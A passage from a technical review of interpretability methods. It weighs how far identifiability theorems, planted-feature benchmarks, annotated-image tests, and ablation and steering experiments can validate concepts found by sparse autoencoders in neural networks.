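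As a small example, suppose neurons 1 and 2 feed factor F, which acts on neurons 4 and 5. Neurons 2 and 3 feed factor G, which acts on neurons 5 and 6. Somebody who could observe only the neurons would find this pattern of influence:

| | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In general, if $A_{ij}$ is 1 when neuron $i$ influences neuron $j$, then

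$$A_{ij}=\bigvee_{k=1}^{m}\left(Q_{ik}\wedge R_{jk}\right)$$

$Q_{ik}$ is 1 if neuron $i$ feeds factor $k$, and $R_{jk}$ is 1 if factor $k$ acts on neuron $j$. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and $\bigvee$ means that at least one of the $m$ factors links neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. The table's Boolean rank is the smallest $m$ that reproduces the whole table, which is two here. A low rank means that a few factors can account for the influences among many neurons.

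Different sets of factors can still produce the same table. To rule this out, Saulus and colleagues add the anchor assumption, an idea from topic modelling. Every factor must have at least one neuron that feeds it and no other factor, and at least one neuron that it alone acts on. In the example, neurons 1 and 4 are anchors for F, and neurons 3 and 6 are anchors for G. Neurons 2 and 5 are connected to both factors, which the assumption allows.

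We can identify the anchors from the table alone. Row 2 contains all the ones in rows 1 and 3, but neither of those rows contains another. Neurons 1 and 3 are therefore anchors, and their rows show that one factor acts on neurons 4 and 5 and the other on 5 and 6. In the same way, the columns for neurons 4 and 6 show which neurons feed each factor. This method doesn't work for every table. If three neurons each influenced a different pair of the three later neurons, no set of factors with anchors could produce the pattern.

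Saulus and colleagues prove that if neurons interact through such factors, the factors form a valid causal abstraction. Fixing some neurons and then computing the factors gives the same result as making the corresponding change in a model that contains only the factors. With anchors, the links are unique up to the numbering of the factors. This uniqueness result takes the table of influences as known. Recovering the table from data requires further assumptions, including that no unrecorded cause acts on several neurons at once.

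A factor's values are harder to determine than its links. Any one-to-one relabelling of the values leaves the neurons' behaviour unchanged, as long as the later computation uses the new labels. But if every factor is a weighted sum of neurons plus a constant, only each factor's scale and zero point are undetermined, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

To find the factors, Saulus and colleagues train a model to predict each neuron from earlier ones through the factors. They use normal runs and runs in which they hold some neurons fixed, and they constrain the model to have anchors, few links and no loops.

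They first tested this on simulated data with 16 to 128 variables and three to eight known factors. For each simulated graph, they trained 60 models and, among those that met the constraints, kept the one that best fit held-out data. The correlation between true and learned factors averaged 0.83 over 13 experiments in which the theory allows a perfect score of 1. A random rotation of the true factors, which mixes them together, still scores about 0.7, so 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds. One setting with 64 variables scored 0.93 against 0.69 for the rotated factors, while one with 16 variables scored only 0.73 against 0.68.

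Saulus and colleagues then examined five small networks, each with 96 hidden neurons, that they had trained to judge whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6. They recorded 200,000 normal runs, plus 500 runs for each neuron in which they replaced its value with one drawn from its usual range. They searched for factors without using labels, then compared the factors with quantities a person might use for the task and with others that should be irrelevant. Their measure of dependence, which also detects nonlinear relations, ranges from 0 when two quantities are unrelated to 1 when one fully determines the other.

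| Quantity | Best match with any factor, average of five networks |
|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.14 |
| Divisible by 7 (control) | 0.07 |
| Divisible by 11 (control) | 0.03 |

The match with divisibility by 2 is strong. Much of the score for divisibility by 6 may follow from it, since every multiple of 6 is even, and a factor that tracked evenness perfectly would score about 0.45 on divisibility by 6. The digit sum, which people use to check divisibility by 3, scored barely higher than divisibility by 5, which is irrelevant to the task. Saulus and colleagues note that the method may have missed something, or the networks may do the task in an unexpected way. Comparing the factors with familiar quantities can't settle which, and an unnamed concept presents the same difficulty.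 The researchers suggest steering experiments with the learned factors as future work.

### Starting from the model's behaviour

In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues search only for concepts that affect a particular behaviour. They first divide a language model's responses into classes, either with expert help or by clustering its output probabilities, as in causal feature learning. They then look for the concepts that separate the classes.

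In their example, a model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, whatever their gender. For occupations in between, such as accountants, it answers yes more often for men. The biographies therefore fall into four classes, with men and women in separate classes only for the middle occupations. Changing only an accountant's gender moves the biography between the two middle classes, and changing only a painter's occupation to lawyer moves it into the top class.

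Goyal and colleagues assume that every concept has such a pair of classes. For some inputs, changing that concept alone turns one behaviour into the other, and changing any other single concept never does. They also assume that the probability of behaviour $c$ depends on the concepts $z$ in a simple way:

$$p(c\mid z)\propto \exp(w_c^\top z)$$

In this formula, $w_c$ contains a weight for each concept. This assumption alone would still allow mixtures, such as the sum and difference of two concepts. Under both assumptions, the concepts are provably unique up to order and scale.

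In practice, the method adds a narrow layer with one unit per concept on top of the language model and trains it to predict the behaviour class. For each pair of classes, training also involves finding two examples that differ by a shift in just one unit. This requirement encourages the layer to separate the concepts.

Goyal and colleagues tested the method on real biographies but simulated the behaviour, so that gender and occupation were its true causes. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 0.86 on a measure that equals 1 when each unit reflects only one cause. The same layer without the single-unit requirement scored 0.05. The two autoencoder features that best predicted the behaviour reached at most 0.49, and features picked using the true causes reached 0.76. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is limited because the autoencoders were not trained to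 predict the behaviour. The simulation was also designed to satisfy the method's assumptions.

Goyal and colleagues then studied real refusals, using harmful prompts, harmless ones and prompts that only look harmful. They grouped the prompts by how likely the model was to refuse, without using the harmfulness labels. The learned layer separated the three kinds of prompt along its two axes, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic. Their evidence for these names is a plot of the prompts, and they didn't change either unit to see whether the model's refusals changed. The swaps in their definition take place in an assumed model of the concepts, so a good fit doesn't show that the language model uses those concepts.

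### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues match claims to evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of observations, interventions and counterfactuals. They also use refusal as their example.

| Evidence | Finding | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | A layer's activity predicts refusal | A researcher can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer helps to produce the refusal |
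| Interventional | Replacing the activity changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | A given change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt that it answered | The change would have mattered for that prompt | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

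Evidence from one row of the table doesn't alone support a claim from a lower row. By this standard, training a sparse autoencoder yields observational evidence, even if a written description accurately predicts its features' activations. Ablation and steering yield interventional evidence. Joshi and colleagues argue that neither kind of evidence is enough to determine what a feature means.

A researcher can get counterfactual evidence about an activation in a neural network by rerunning the same prompt with that activation changed. Getting such evidence about a concept is harder, because the researcher has to know which activations should change with the concept and which should stay the same. Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims need a structural model that specifies what to hold fixed, and nobody has written one for an unnamed concept.

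Stronger evidence also doesn't guarantee a unique answer. An ablation may prove that a set of neurons affects refusal even though ablating another set would have had the same effect. Joshi and colleagues treat identifiability as a separate requirement for this reason.

Interpretability papers often blur these differences. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers in a pilot study and judged that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the paper's method supports. The figure is rough because they inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

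Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should instead judge a method by whether it helps with well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task carries over to others only if it rules out internal explanations that would work on the first task but fail on later ones.

### How plausible the assumptions are in large networks

Neural networks are in some ways well suited to these methods, because a researcher can record every neuron and set any of them to a chosen value. But even the small divisibility test seems to break the condition that no common cause goes unrecorded. Saulus and colleagues recorded the 96 hidden neurons but not the input digits, which influence the whole first layer.

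The theory also assumes that the researcher knows the true number of factors. A researcher might know it for a small arithmetic network, but nobody knows it for a language model. The autoencoders that Goyal and colleagues examined had 32,000 or 128,000 features per layer, and those sizes were design choices.

Saulus and colleagues defend anchors by pointing to marker genes, which can identify a single type of cell, and to specialised brain regions. They think it reasonable to assume that some neurons in a large network contribute to only one concept. The assumption requires just two such neurons per factor, so it can hold even if most neurons have several roles. A bigger problem is that the layers of a standard network are densely connected, so nearly every neuron has at least a slight influence on every neuron in the next layer. If the table of influences is all ones, it has a rank of one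 and no visible structure. Anchors appear only after someone decides which influences are weak enough to ignore, and a different threshold could give different factors.

Goyal and colleagues' method mainly assumes that, for each concept, some change in behaviour depends on that concept alone. This seems plausible for gender in the salary example, where a researcher can check by editing a biography. They describe the assumption as unverifiable for refusal. It would be harder still to check for a concept that people don't hold, because nobody would know how to write two prompts that differ only in that concept. A concept that always acts together with another would violate the assumption.

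If the assumptions of a uniqueness theorem hold, separate searches with enough data and successful training should recover the same variables, apart from the differences the theorem allows. Researchers can check whether they do. Persistent disagreement would mean that either an assumption or the training had failed. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because every search imposes the same constraints and the results could all be wrong in the same way.

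## Trials on systems where the right answer is known

Researchers can test a validation procedure on a system whose concepts they already know and count the procedure's mistakes. This can expose errors that repeating a search would miss because every run shares them. A mistake is either a false acceptance, where a feature passes even though it doesn't stand for the concept in question, or a false rejection, where a real concept fails. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which compares methods for auditing language models, uses the simplest case, in which the researchers plant nothing in the data and every detection is therefore a false positive.

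How much researchers know depends on the system. With artificial data, they know the features because they chose them. With a physics simulation, they know the true state of every event but not how the network represents it. With photographs, they know only what human annotators wrote down.

### Planted features

To plant features, researchers choose a set of directions and add them together in random, sparse combinations to make artificial activations. They then train a sparse autoencoder on the activations alone and compare the directions it learns with the ones they chose. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 planted directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Three types of autoencoder explained 67% to 73% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the planted directions, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well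 even when nearly all the directions it learns are wrong. A fourth type recovered nearly all the planted directions in one version of the test.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made the artificial data more realistic. Some of their 16,384 planted features tend to occur together, and some can occur only alongside a more general one, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". None of the five types of autoencoder they tried recovered the features perfectly. They call the benchmark a lower-bound test, because a method that fails when concepts really are straight directions is unlikely to work on a real network.

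Even a correctly recovered direction may belong to a feature that never responds to the concept. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, checked for this in a small network that compresses 32 numbers into eight neurons and then reconstructs them. The network learned to represent 22 of the 32, each with a known direction. Bal trained autoencoders with 128 features on the eight neurons and paired each known direction with the closest learned one. Bal counted a direction as recovered if the pair's cosine similarity was at least 0.90, ignoring the sign. Bal then presented each input alone in 500 samples. If the paired feature was never active, Bal called it causally inert, because ablating a value of zero changes nothing.

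| | Well-trained autoencoder (4 features active at once) | Degraded autoencoder (13 active at once) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted features recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered but inert | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Median ablation specificity | 134 | 68 |

Ablation specificity is the change in the targeted output divided by the average change in the other outputs. The high medians mean that most recovered features had the effects expected from their directions.

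All five inert matches arose because the matching rule ignored the sign of a feature's direction. For example, planted features 1 and 8 point in almost exactly opposite directions, and the autoencoder learned a single feature for the line they share. Its value can't be negative, so it responds to feature 1 and never to feature 8, but its direction matches feature 8 with a cosine of 0.9997 once the sign is ignored. A rule that accounted for sign would have rejected all five matches, so these error rates partly reflect an avoidable flaw in the matching. The learned feature can still be used to steer, since pushing it in the negative direction raised the output for feature 8 by 310 times as much as the other outputs. A researcher who started from this feature without knowing the planted ones would probably describe feature 1 correctly and overlook feature 8.

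Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure, stating that up to 77% of the features passing the 0.90 bar were inert. That figure is 17 of all 22 pairs, including poor matches, from an earlier run of the degraded autoencoder. Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed the bar. The recovery rate in the degraded setting was also unstable, at about 11% of features in the earlier experiments and 82% in the later one. Bal attributes the changed counts to training that converged on different weights, but this explanation seems incomplete because the three earlier runs had varied by only about six percentage points.

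Bal also tried the audit on GPT-2, where nobody knows the true directions. For each of 83 concepts, such as beekeeping, Bal estimated a direction from eight prompts about the concept and eight others. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a match, and one of those matches was inert. The other 76 may have failed because the estimated directions were poor. One learned feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

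Planted features can also test the scores used to grade whole dictionaries. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six scores from a standard suite. Two of them rely on ablation, or removing features. The first removes the features most important to a classifier for one class and measures whether this damages that classifier more than others. The second removes features linked to a misleading cue and measures whether a biased classifier becomes less biased. When Chanin ablated 500 features at a time on a real language model, both scores fell as the autoencoder trained, as though training made it worse. On planted features, the second score was negatively correlated with true quality when many features were ablated.

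The most reliable score used classifiers trained on 113 labelled datasets. Two other scores couldn't be tested on planted features because they need concepts with names in ordinary language. These results are averages over a dictionary, so ablating a single feature may still be informative. But they mean an ablation score needs its own trial before anyone uses it to decide which features are real.

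### A simulated neutrino detector

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studies PolarBERT, a network trained on simulated data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT summarises the light pulses from each event in 256 numbers. A final component, the direction head, uses this summary to predict where the neutrino came from. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on the summaries. They divided a million events into five separate sets so that they never confirmed a feature on the events used to find it.

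They fixed the rules for each stage in advance. A feature that passes the first stage is a candidate, one that also passes the controls on new events is validated, and one that then passes an intervention test is causal. Their main success was a feature for "bright-clean" events, which have a lot of light and few pulses flagged as possible noise.

| Stage | Main rule | Bright-clean feature |
|---|---|---|
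| Association | AUROC of at least 0.75 on the discovery events | 0.91 |
| Selectivity | Still separates the events after matching on other variables | 0.79 on new events |
| Use by the direction head | Removal raises the error by at least 0.05° and clearly more than removing matched controls | 0.03°, fails |
| Use by an uncertainty head | Removal shifts the predicted log error by at least 0.02 and clearly more than removing matched controls | 0.31, passes |

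AUROC is the probability that a random event with the property activates the feature more than a random event without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the second stage, the researchers compared events with similar pulse counts, total light and true direction. This rules out features that only seem to track cleanliness because clean events tend to be brighter. The controls in the last two stages were 20 features active about as often as the tested one. "Clearly more" means at least two standard deviations above the controls' average effect.

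Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues list 13 leading features, seven for clean events and six for noisy ones. Two met the full standard, and the team kept a third as a secondary result because it survived the controls despite an AUROC of only 0.70. Nine failed. The remaining one tends to be more active in brighter events, but its activity can't be used to tell individual bright events from dim ones. Removing it still raised the direction error by 11° to 15°, so researchers relying on ablation alone might have accepted it as a brightness concept.

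A feature's strongest activations can be misleading. Among the 1% of events that most strongly activated one failed feature, noisy events were 19 times as common as in the whole sample, compared with seven times for the feature that passed. But the failed feature was active on only 2.4% of events and had an AUROC of 0.66.

The failure may also be unfair to that feature. If a feature is active on a fraction $r$ of the events with a property and on none without it, then

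$$\mathrm{AUROC}=r+\frac{1-r}{2}=\frac{1+r}{2}$$

To reach 0.75, $r$ must be at least 0.5. A feature that is never wrong will therefore fail if it covers fewer than half the cases. This matters because autoencoders often split one concept into several narrower features.

Repeating the whole procedure with other random seeds changed whether some features passed. A version of the bright-clean feature appeared in all four dictionaries and passed in three. The noise feature passed in only one, so anyone who had trained just that dictionary would have reported it with too much confidence.

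The intervention tests show that a validated concept can matter for one task but not another. Replacing the entire summary with an average changed the predicted direction by 56°, but removing the bright-clean feature raised the direction error by only 0.03°, about the same as removing a control. Copying values typical of clean events into noisy ones also had no more effect than the controls. The researchers then trained a second component, the uncertainty head, to predict the size of the direction error from the same summary. Removing the bright-clean feature raised this prediction in all four dictionaries.

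Supervised probes found more than the individual features did. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained on the full activations with labels. One probe distinguished events with large direction errors from those with small ones at an AUROC of 0.925, while no single feature passed for that property. Another probe explained 52% of the variance in a measure of how line-like the light pattern is, while the best single feature explained 12%. The information was in the network but spread across many features. The choice of layer also mattered. No feature for depth in the detector passed at the final layer, but one at the second layer had an AUROC of 0.986.

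Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also found an unnamed direction in the summary that affects the direction head's output. They calculated how strongly the output responds to small changes in the summary, and this one direction accounted for 98% of the total response on held-out events. It came out almost the same on two separate sets of events, and moving the activations along it changed the predictions. It matched none of the physical quantities they tried. For a typical event it accounts for almost none of the response, so it isn't a general explanation of the head. The direction is stable and the head uses it, but it could never have become a candidate under the protocol, because the first step requires a label and so excludes every unnamed concept, real or not.

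### Photographs with human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, treated human descriptions as the right answer. They used bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and everyday scenes annotated with 80 kinds of object. For each attribute, they looked for a group of up to three autoencoder features that together were active on the images with that attribute. They first chose the feature that best fit the annotations, then added features to cover images the group had missed.

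Larger dictionaries gave better matches even when the autoencoder was untrained, because more features mean more chances of an accidental match. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

To check the matches, they used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, such as a bird's breast from solid to spotted. The features matched to "spotted" should then switch on, and those matched to "solid" should switch off. If the first group switches on in 60% of pairs and the second switches off in 50%, and neither ever changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 out of a possible 2. After removing flawed edits, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images. They also had 2,534 pairs of scenes, in which the edit always removed an object.

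Scores on this test were close to zero for untrained autoencoders and random activations. Three measures from earlier work separated these less clearly from trained autoencoders, and one of them gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones. Features that matched well did not always respond well to the edits. For one type of autoencoder, larger dictionaries matched the bird attributes better but responded much worse to edits. In the scenes, the scores for matching and for response to edits were almost unrelated for groups of features and negatively correlated for single features.

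Klotz and colleagues report averages over attributes rather than the share of attributes that passed. For the bird attributes, every type of autoencoder matched the annotations much less closely than supervised probes did. Probes are an imperfect standard because they can use anything that correlates with the label. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), a probe for buildings seemed to rely partly on the sky.

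The edits also test whether features respond when they shouldn't. Features matched to unedited attributes still switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but 21% is a lot for features that are supposed to be selective. Faulty edits may explain some of these responses. In a blind check, reviewers rejected about 11% of the bird edits that an automatic classifier had passed. For the scenes, the researchers checked by hand all 2,504 edits that the classifier had passed, rejected 36% of them, and kept only pairs that a person had approved.

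Some apparent failures came from the annotations. Features matched to orange upperparts responded to birds that were orange underneath, so they probably captured the colour but not its position. A feature matched to "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes with no visible ball, which is a real mismatch. For purple underparts, which are very rare in the data, none of the four strongest activations was correct.

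### Applying the error rates to unnamed concepts

People chose the concepts in the neutrino and image trials because they could label them. Concepts that are easy to label tend to be common and clearly defined, which may also make them easier to recover. Planted features have a similar advantage, because researchers build them as straight directions. An unnamed concept could be as rare as purple underparts or as widely spread as the line-like light pattern. Success on known concepts therefore sets an upper limit on how much to trust the same procedure with unnamed ones. The same limit applies to the AlphaZero researchers' checks of their method on known chess themes.

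A reasonable objection is that human categories may fit a network badly, so its own concepts could be easier to recover than ours. The orange birds are a small example, and the neutrino direction head didn't use the named concepts but depended on an unnamed direction. Trials with human labels could therefore exaggerate the rate of false rejections, but this gives no reason to expect fewer false acceptances. In the neutrino study, the controls for brightness and pulse count only worked because the researchers knew which events were clean. Without a label, they couldn't have made those comparisons, and more spurious features would probably have passed.

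Confidence in an accepted feature also depends on what share of the candidates are real. Suppose a procedure accepts 80% of real concepts and 5% of spurious ones. In a trial with 500 of each, it accepts 400 real concepts and 25 spurious ones, so 94% of its acceptances are correct. If researchers then apply it to 1,000 unexplained features, of which only ten are real new concepts, it accepts eight real ones and about 50 spurious ones, so only 14% of its acceptances are correct.

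In the second case, the false acceptance rate would have to be about 0.8% or lower for even half of the acceptances to be correct. If a procedure accepts none of $n$ independent spurious candidates, the 95% upper limit on its false acceptance rate is roughly $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.8% would therefore require testing about 370 spurious candidates and accepting none. Bal's audit had 22 planted features in total. Artificial data could easily supply hundreds of spurious candidates, though they might be easier to reject than the ones in a real network.

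## Experiments that remove, amplify or swap the discovered feature

Researchers can remove a feature, amplify it or copy in its value from another input even if they have no rule for it. These experiments can't confirm what the feature means, but they can show whether the network uses it if researchers measure the effect properly and rule out other explanations. A random direction might have had as large an effect, the feature might exist in only one training run, or the edit might have pushed the network into a state it never reaches by itself.

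### Measuring the effect of an edit

Researchers usually choose features for these experiments by correlation. They record the network on many prompts and look for features whose values rise and fall with some behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examined whether such scores predict what happens when somebody edits the feature. They measure the effect of an edit by its intervention attribution:

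$$\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top\,\nabla F(H)\big]$$

$H$ is the network's activations on a prompt, and $\Delta(H)$ is the edit that the experimenter adds to them. $F$ is an output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ is the rate at which the output changes with each activation. To compute the attribution, the experimenter multiplies each part of the edit by the matching rate, adds up the results and averages them over prompts.

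In the toy network with two neurons, ablating feature A adds (−3, −4) to the activations. The score is the first neuron's activation plus half the second's, so its gradient is (1, 0.5). The attribution is therefore −3 × 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −5. This equals the actual change in the score because the score is a weighted sum of the activations. In a real network, the gradient changes as the activations change, so the attribution is reliable only for fairly small edits. However, it takes little compute, because one backward pass per prompt, the calculation also used in training, gives the gradient needed for every feature at once.

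### Why correlation doesn't determine the effect

Suppose the values of two neurons are equal on every recorded prompt, and the output is always twice that shared value. Many different networks would produce these recordings.

| How the network computes its output | Effect of subtracting 1 from neuron 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 × neuron 1 | −2 |
| neuron 1 + neuron 2 | −1 |
| 2 × neuron 2 | 0 |
| 3 × neuron 2 − neuron 1 | +1 |

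Neuron 1 correlates perfectly with the output in all four networks, so the correlation doesn't determine the size of the effect or even its direction. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if the average edit moves the activations in a direction along which the recordings never varied, then for any possible effect, some function matches all the recordings and has that effect. In that case, no score computed from the recordings alone can determine the effect.

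The condition was easy to meet in their data. They compared prompts only with others that had the same task, answer and length, so each group used for evaluation had at most 11 prompts. The differences among 11 points span at most ten dimensions, and the typical steering edit lay almost entirely outside those dimensions. Larger groups would span more dimensions, but adding prompts would not help when two neurons always move together. The theorem is less of an obstacle for someone who has the network itself, because the gradient provides the information missing from the recordings.

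A second result explains where a correlation goes wrong. Guo and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts the output from a feature's score, which makes it a simple kind of probe. They then multiply the line's slope by the average edit to get the change that the probe implies, $\rho(\Delta)$. Its error splits exactly into three terms:

$$\rho(\Delta)-\alpha(\Delta)=\underbrace{s}_{\text{Stein residual}}+\underbrace{c}_{\text{omitted variable}}-\underbrace{e}_{\text{edit–gradient covariance}}$$

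The Stein residual is the difference between the slope of the line across prompts and the network's sensitivity at each prompt, averaged over the prompts. If the output is 0 for one cluster of prompts and 1 for another, and hardly changes within either, the line slopes upward even though a small edit to any actual prompt barely changes the output.

The omitted-variable term arises when the feature's score is correlated with something the edit doesn't change. In the third network in the table, neuron 2 causes the entire effect that the probe attributes to neuron 1.

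The last term matters for ablation, where the size of the edit varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose ablation subtracts 10 from the feature on one prompt, where the output is insensitive to it, and nothing on another, where each unit would change the output by 1. The real effect is zero on both prompts, but multiplying the average edit of −5 by the average sensitivity of 0.5 gives −2.5. Steering adds the same amount on every prompt, so this term is zero.

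### How well gradients predict real edits

Guo and colleagues tested these ideas on four language models, each with a publicly available autoencoder, and eleven tasks such as naming a country's capital or subtracting two-digit numbers. They chose candidate features with FDFI, a statistical importance score that accounts for correlations among features. They then removed one feature at a time and checked whether the gradient and the probe had correctly predicted if the answer's log-probability would rise or fall.

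| Model | Right direction, gradient | Right direction, probe | Typical attribution as a share of the probe's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 4.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 3.2% |

The probe scores worse than guessing because a prediction of no change counts as wrong. It reads only the last position in the prompt, and many features are active only at earlier positions. For about a third of the candidates in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, it predicted little or no effect although the attribution was not negligible. When Guo and colleagues averaged over positions instead, these misses almost disappeared. The new probes still greatly overestimated the effects, and they got the direction wrong for 16% to 54% of features, depending on the model and the kind of average.

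Predicting the direction of an effect is a fairly easy test. The gradient's predictions also correlated strongly with the size of the effects in GPT-2 and Llama (0.94 and 0.97), but less strongly in the Gemma models (0.60 and 0.57).

For steering, the gradient-based attribution was almost perfect when the steps were small. When the added amount equalled the feature's highest recorded activation, the attribution was off by more than half for 4% to 24% of the candidates. At five times that amount, this rose to 65% to 74%. Anyone who amplifies a feature strongly therefore has to measure the effect by running the experiment rather than estimate it from the gradient.

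One of their examples shows that ranking features by correlation can mislead. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability to only 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though ablating the top-ranked feature changed the activations four times as much as ablating the 23rd. The changes predicted from the gradient were close to the real ones, at 0.012 and 0.224 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.015 and 0.201.

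This case is favourable by design because Guo and colleagues wrote the rule for choosing it after seeing their overall results. The rule admitted only tasks where features picked by attribution had a larger effect than those picked by FDFI, and only one task qualified. They also made a less selective comparison across 28 combinations of model and task. In each, they steered the candidates in steps as large as each candidate's highest activation and identified the one with the largest response per unit of steering. Attribution ranked this candidate first in 16 combinations, FDFI in three and the probe in one. Random choice would pick it in about three.

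These successes don't confirm any concept. The gradient and the measured effect come from the same network, so for a small enough edit they would agree just as well along a random direction. Attribution therefore measures an effect rather than providing a test that a feature could fail.

The measured effect also depends on which output is measured. All eleven tasks have a known answer to track, but a researcher studying an unnamed feature may not know which output to watch. The feature that barely affected "Turkish" could matter a great deal to some other prediction, much as the bright-clean feature in the neutrino network mattered for estimating uncertainty but not direction. A small effect on one output is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the feature. Even if removing the feature has little effect on every output, other components may have made up for the loss.

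### Why a large effect leaves the content open

A feature has an input role (what activates it) and an output role (how it affects the rest of the computation), and the two may not resemble each other. For example, a feature could be active throughout a quotation and make a closing quotation mark more likely. People would call it a quotation feature if they looked only at the texts that activate it, or a punctuation feature if they looked only at its effects.

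Several studies cited by Guo and colleagues, including one by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov from 2025, found that evidence from the input and output sides rarely coincides. The two "Turkish" features fit this pattern, since the one with the stronger statistical link to the answer had a much weaker effect on it. The parasite features that Sutter and colleagues described are an extreme case because they join two unrelated directions.

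Ablation and steering show only how a feature affects the output, and often only a small part of that effect. Removing the 23rd-ranked feature makes "Turkish" more likely, so the feature lowers the probability of that answer. Removing it also raised the probability of "Arabic" for a prompt about Lebanon from 0.448 to 0.462, and of "Italian" for one about Italy from 0.622 to 0.629. The feature might stand for other languages spoken in these countries, reflect a general tendency to avoid committing to one answer, or favour a different way of continuing the sentence, such as "a" or "many". Any of these would lower the probability of the correct language.

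The two interpretations lead to different predictions about what else removing the feature would change. If the feature stands for rival languages, removing it should lower the probability of particular words such as "Kurdish". If it represents general caution, removing it should also make the model more confident at arithmetic. To choose between them, a researcher needs to specify these other effects, because the large effect on "Turkish" doesn't show which interpretation is right.

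### Comparison with random dictionaries

In a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, some could have a large effect even if every direction were meaningless. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests how much random directions can achieve by comparing ordinary autoencoders with versions in which one part is kept at or near its random starting values. The frozen-decoder version has random directions, and only its encoder learns when to use them. In the frozen-encoder version, each feature responds to a random combination of neurons, but training can change its threshold and direction. The soft-frozen version lets training adjust each direction as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above.

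The editing test uses facts about places. Given a sentence such as "Paris is in France", an algorithm learns which feature values to copy from "Tokyo" so that the model will put Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score is the average of two parts, how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. These are the results for one type of autoencoder in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs:

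| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.56 |

The paper's conclusion that a good editing score can't distinguish learned features from random ones seems too strong. The score is an average of two parts, so an edit that changed nothing would fail the first part completely, succeed on the second and score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.56 is therefore only slightly better than making no edit, though frozen decoders with other settings scored from 0.55 to 0.62 at this layer. At a later layer of the same model, even the fully trained autoencoder scored only 0.51, so the comparison there provides little evidence about either kind of feature.

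The soft-frozen version is the main challenge to trained autoencoders, but it isn't really random. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which lets it turn by up to 37°. A direction that starts out unrelated to a true feature can therefore still reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The paper correctly calculates that a random direction has almost no chance of starting within a cosine of 0.8 of any particular true feature, but a partial match could still be useful.

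Further results in the paper support this reading. Raising the required cosine to 0.90 and then 0.95 lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.71 and 0.68, and the score was 0.56 when the directions were fixed. So a little learning appears to achieve most of what full training does. Even so, an editing score does not prove that a feature's exact direction is right.

The test also measures groups of features that an algorithm selected using known facts, which is impossible for a concept without a label. A researcher can adapt the same control to a single unnamed feature by training several dictionaries with frozen decoders, running the original search on each, and ablating the best candidate from each. Ablating the unnamed feature must have a larger effect than ablating any of these candidates. An average random feature would be too weak a comparison, because the unnamed feature was chosen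 from 73,728 candidates. The edits should also be of equal size, since larger changes to the activations can disturb the output more.

### Repeating the ablation in a second training run

Paulo and Belrose found that an autoencoder retrained from a different random start often learns different directions. *Sanity Checks* also cites work by Leask and colleagues, who concluded in 2025 that sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis. Most studies of the problem compare the directions, but for a causal claim it matters more whether removing the feature has the same effect in a new run.

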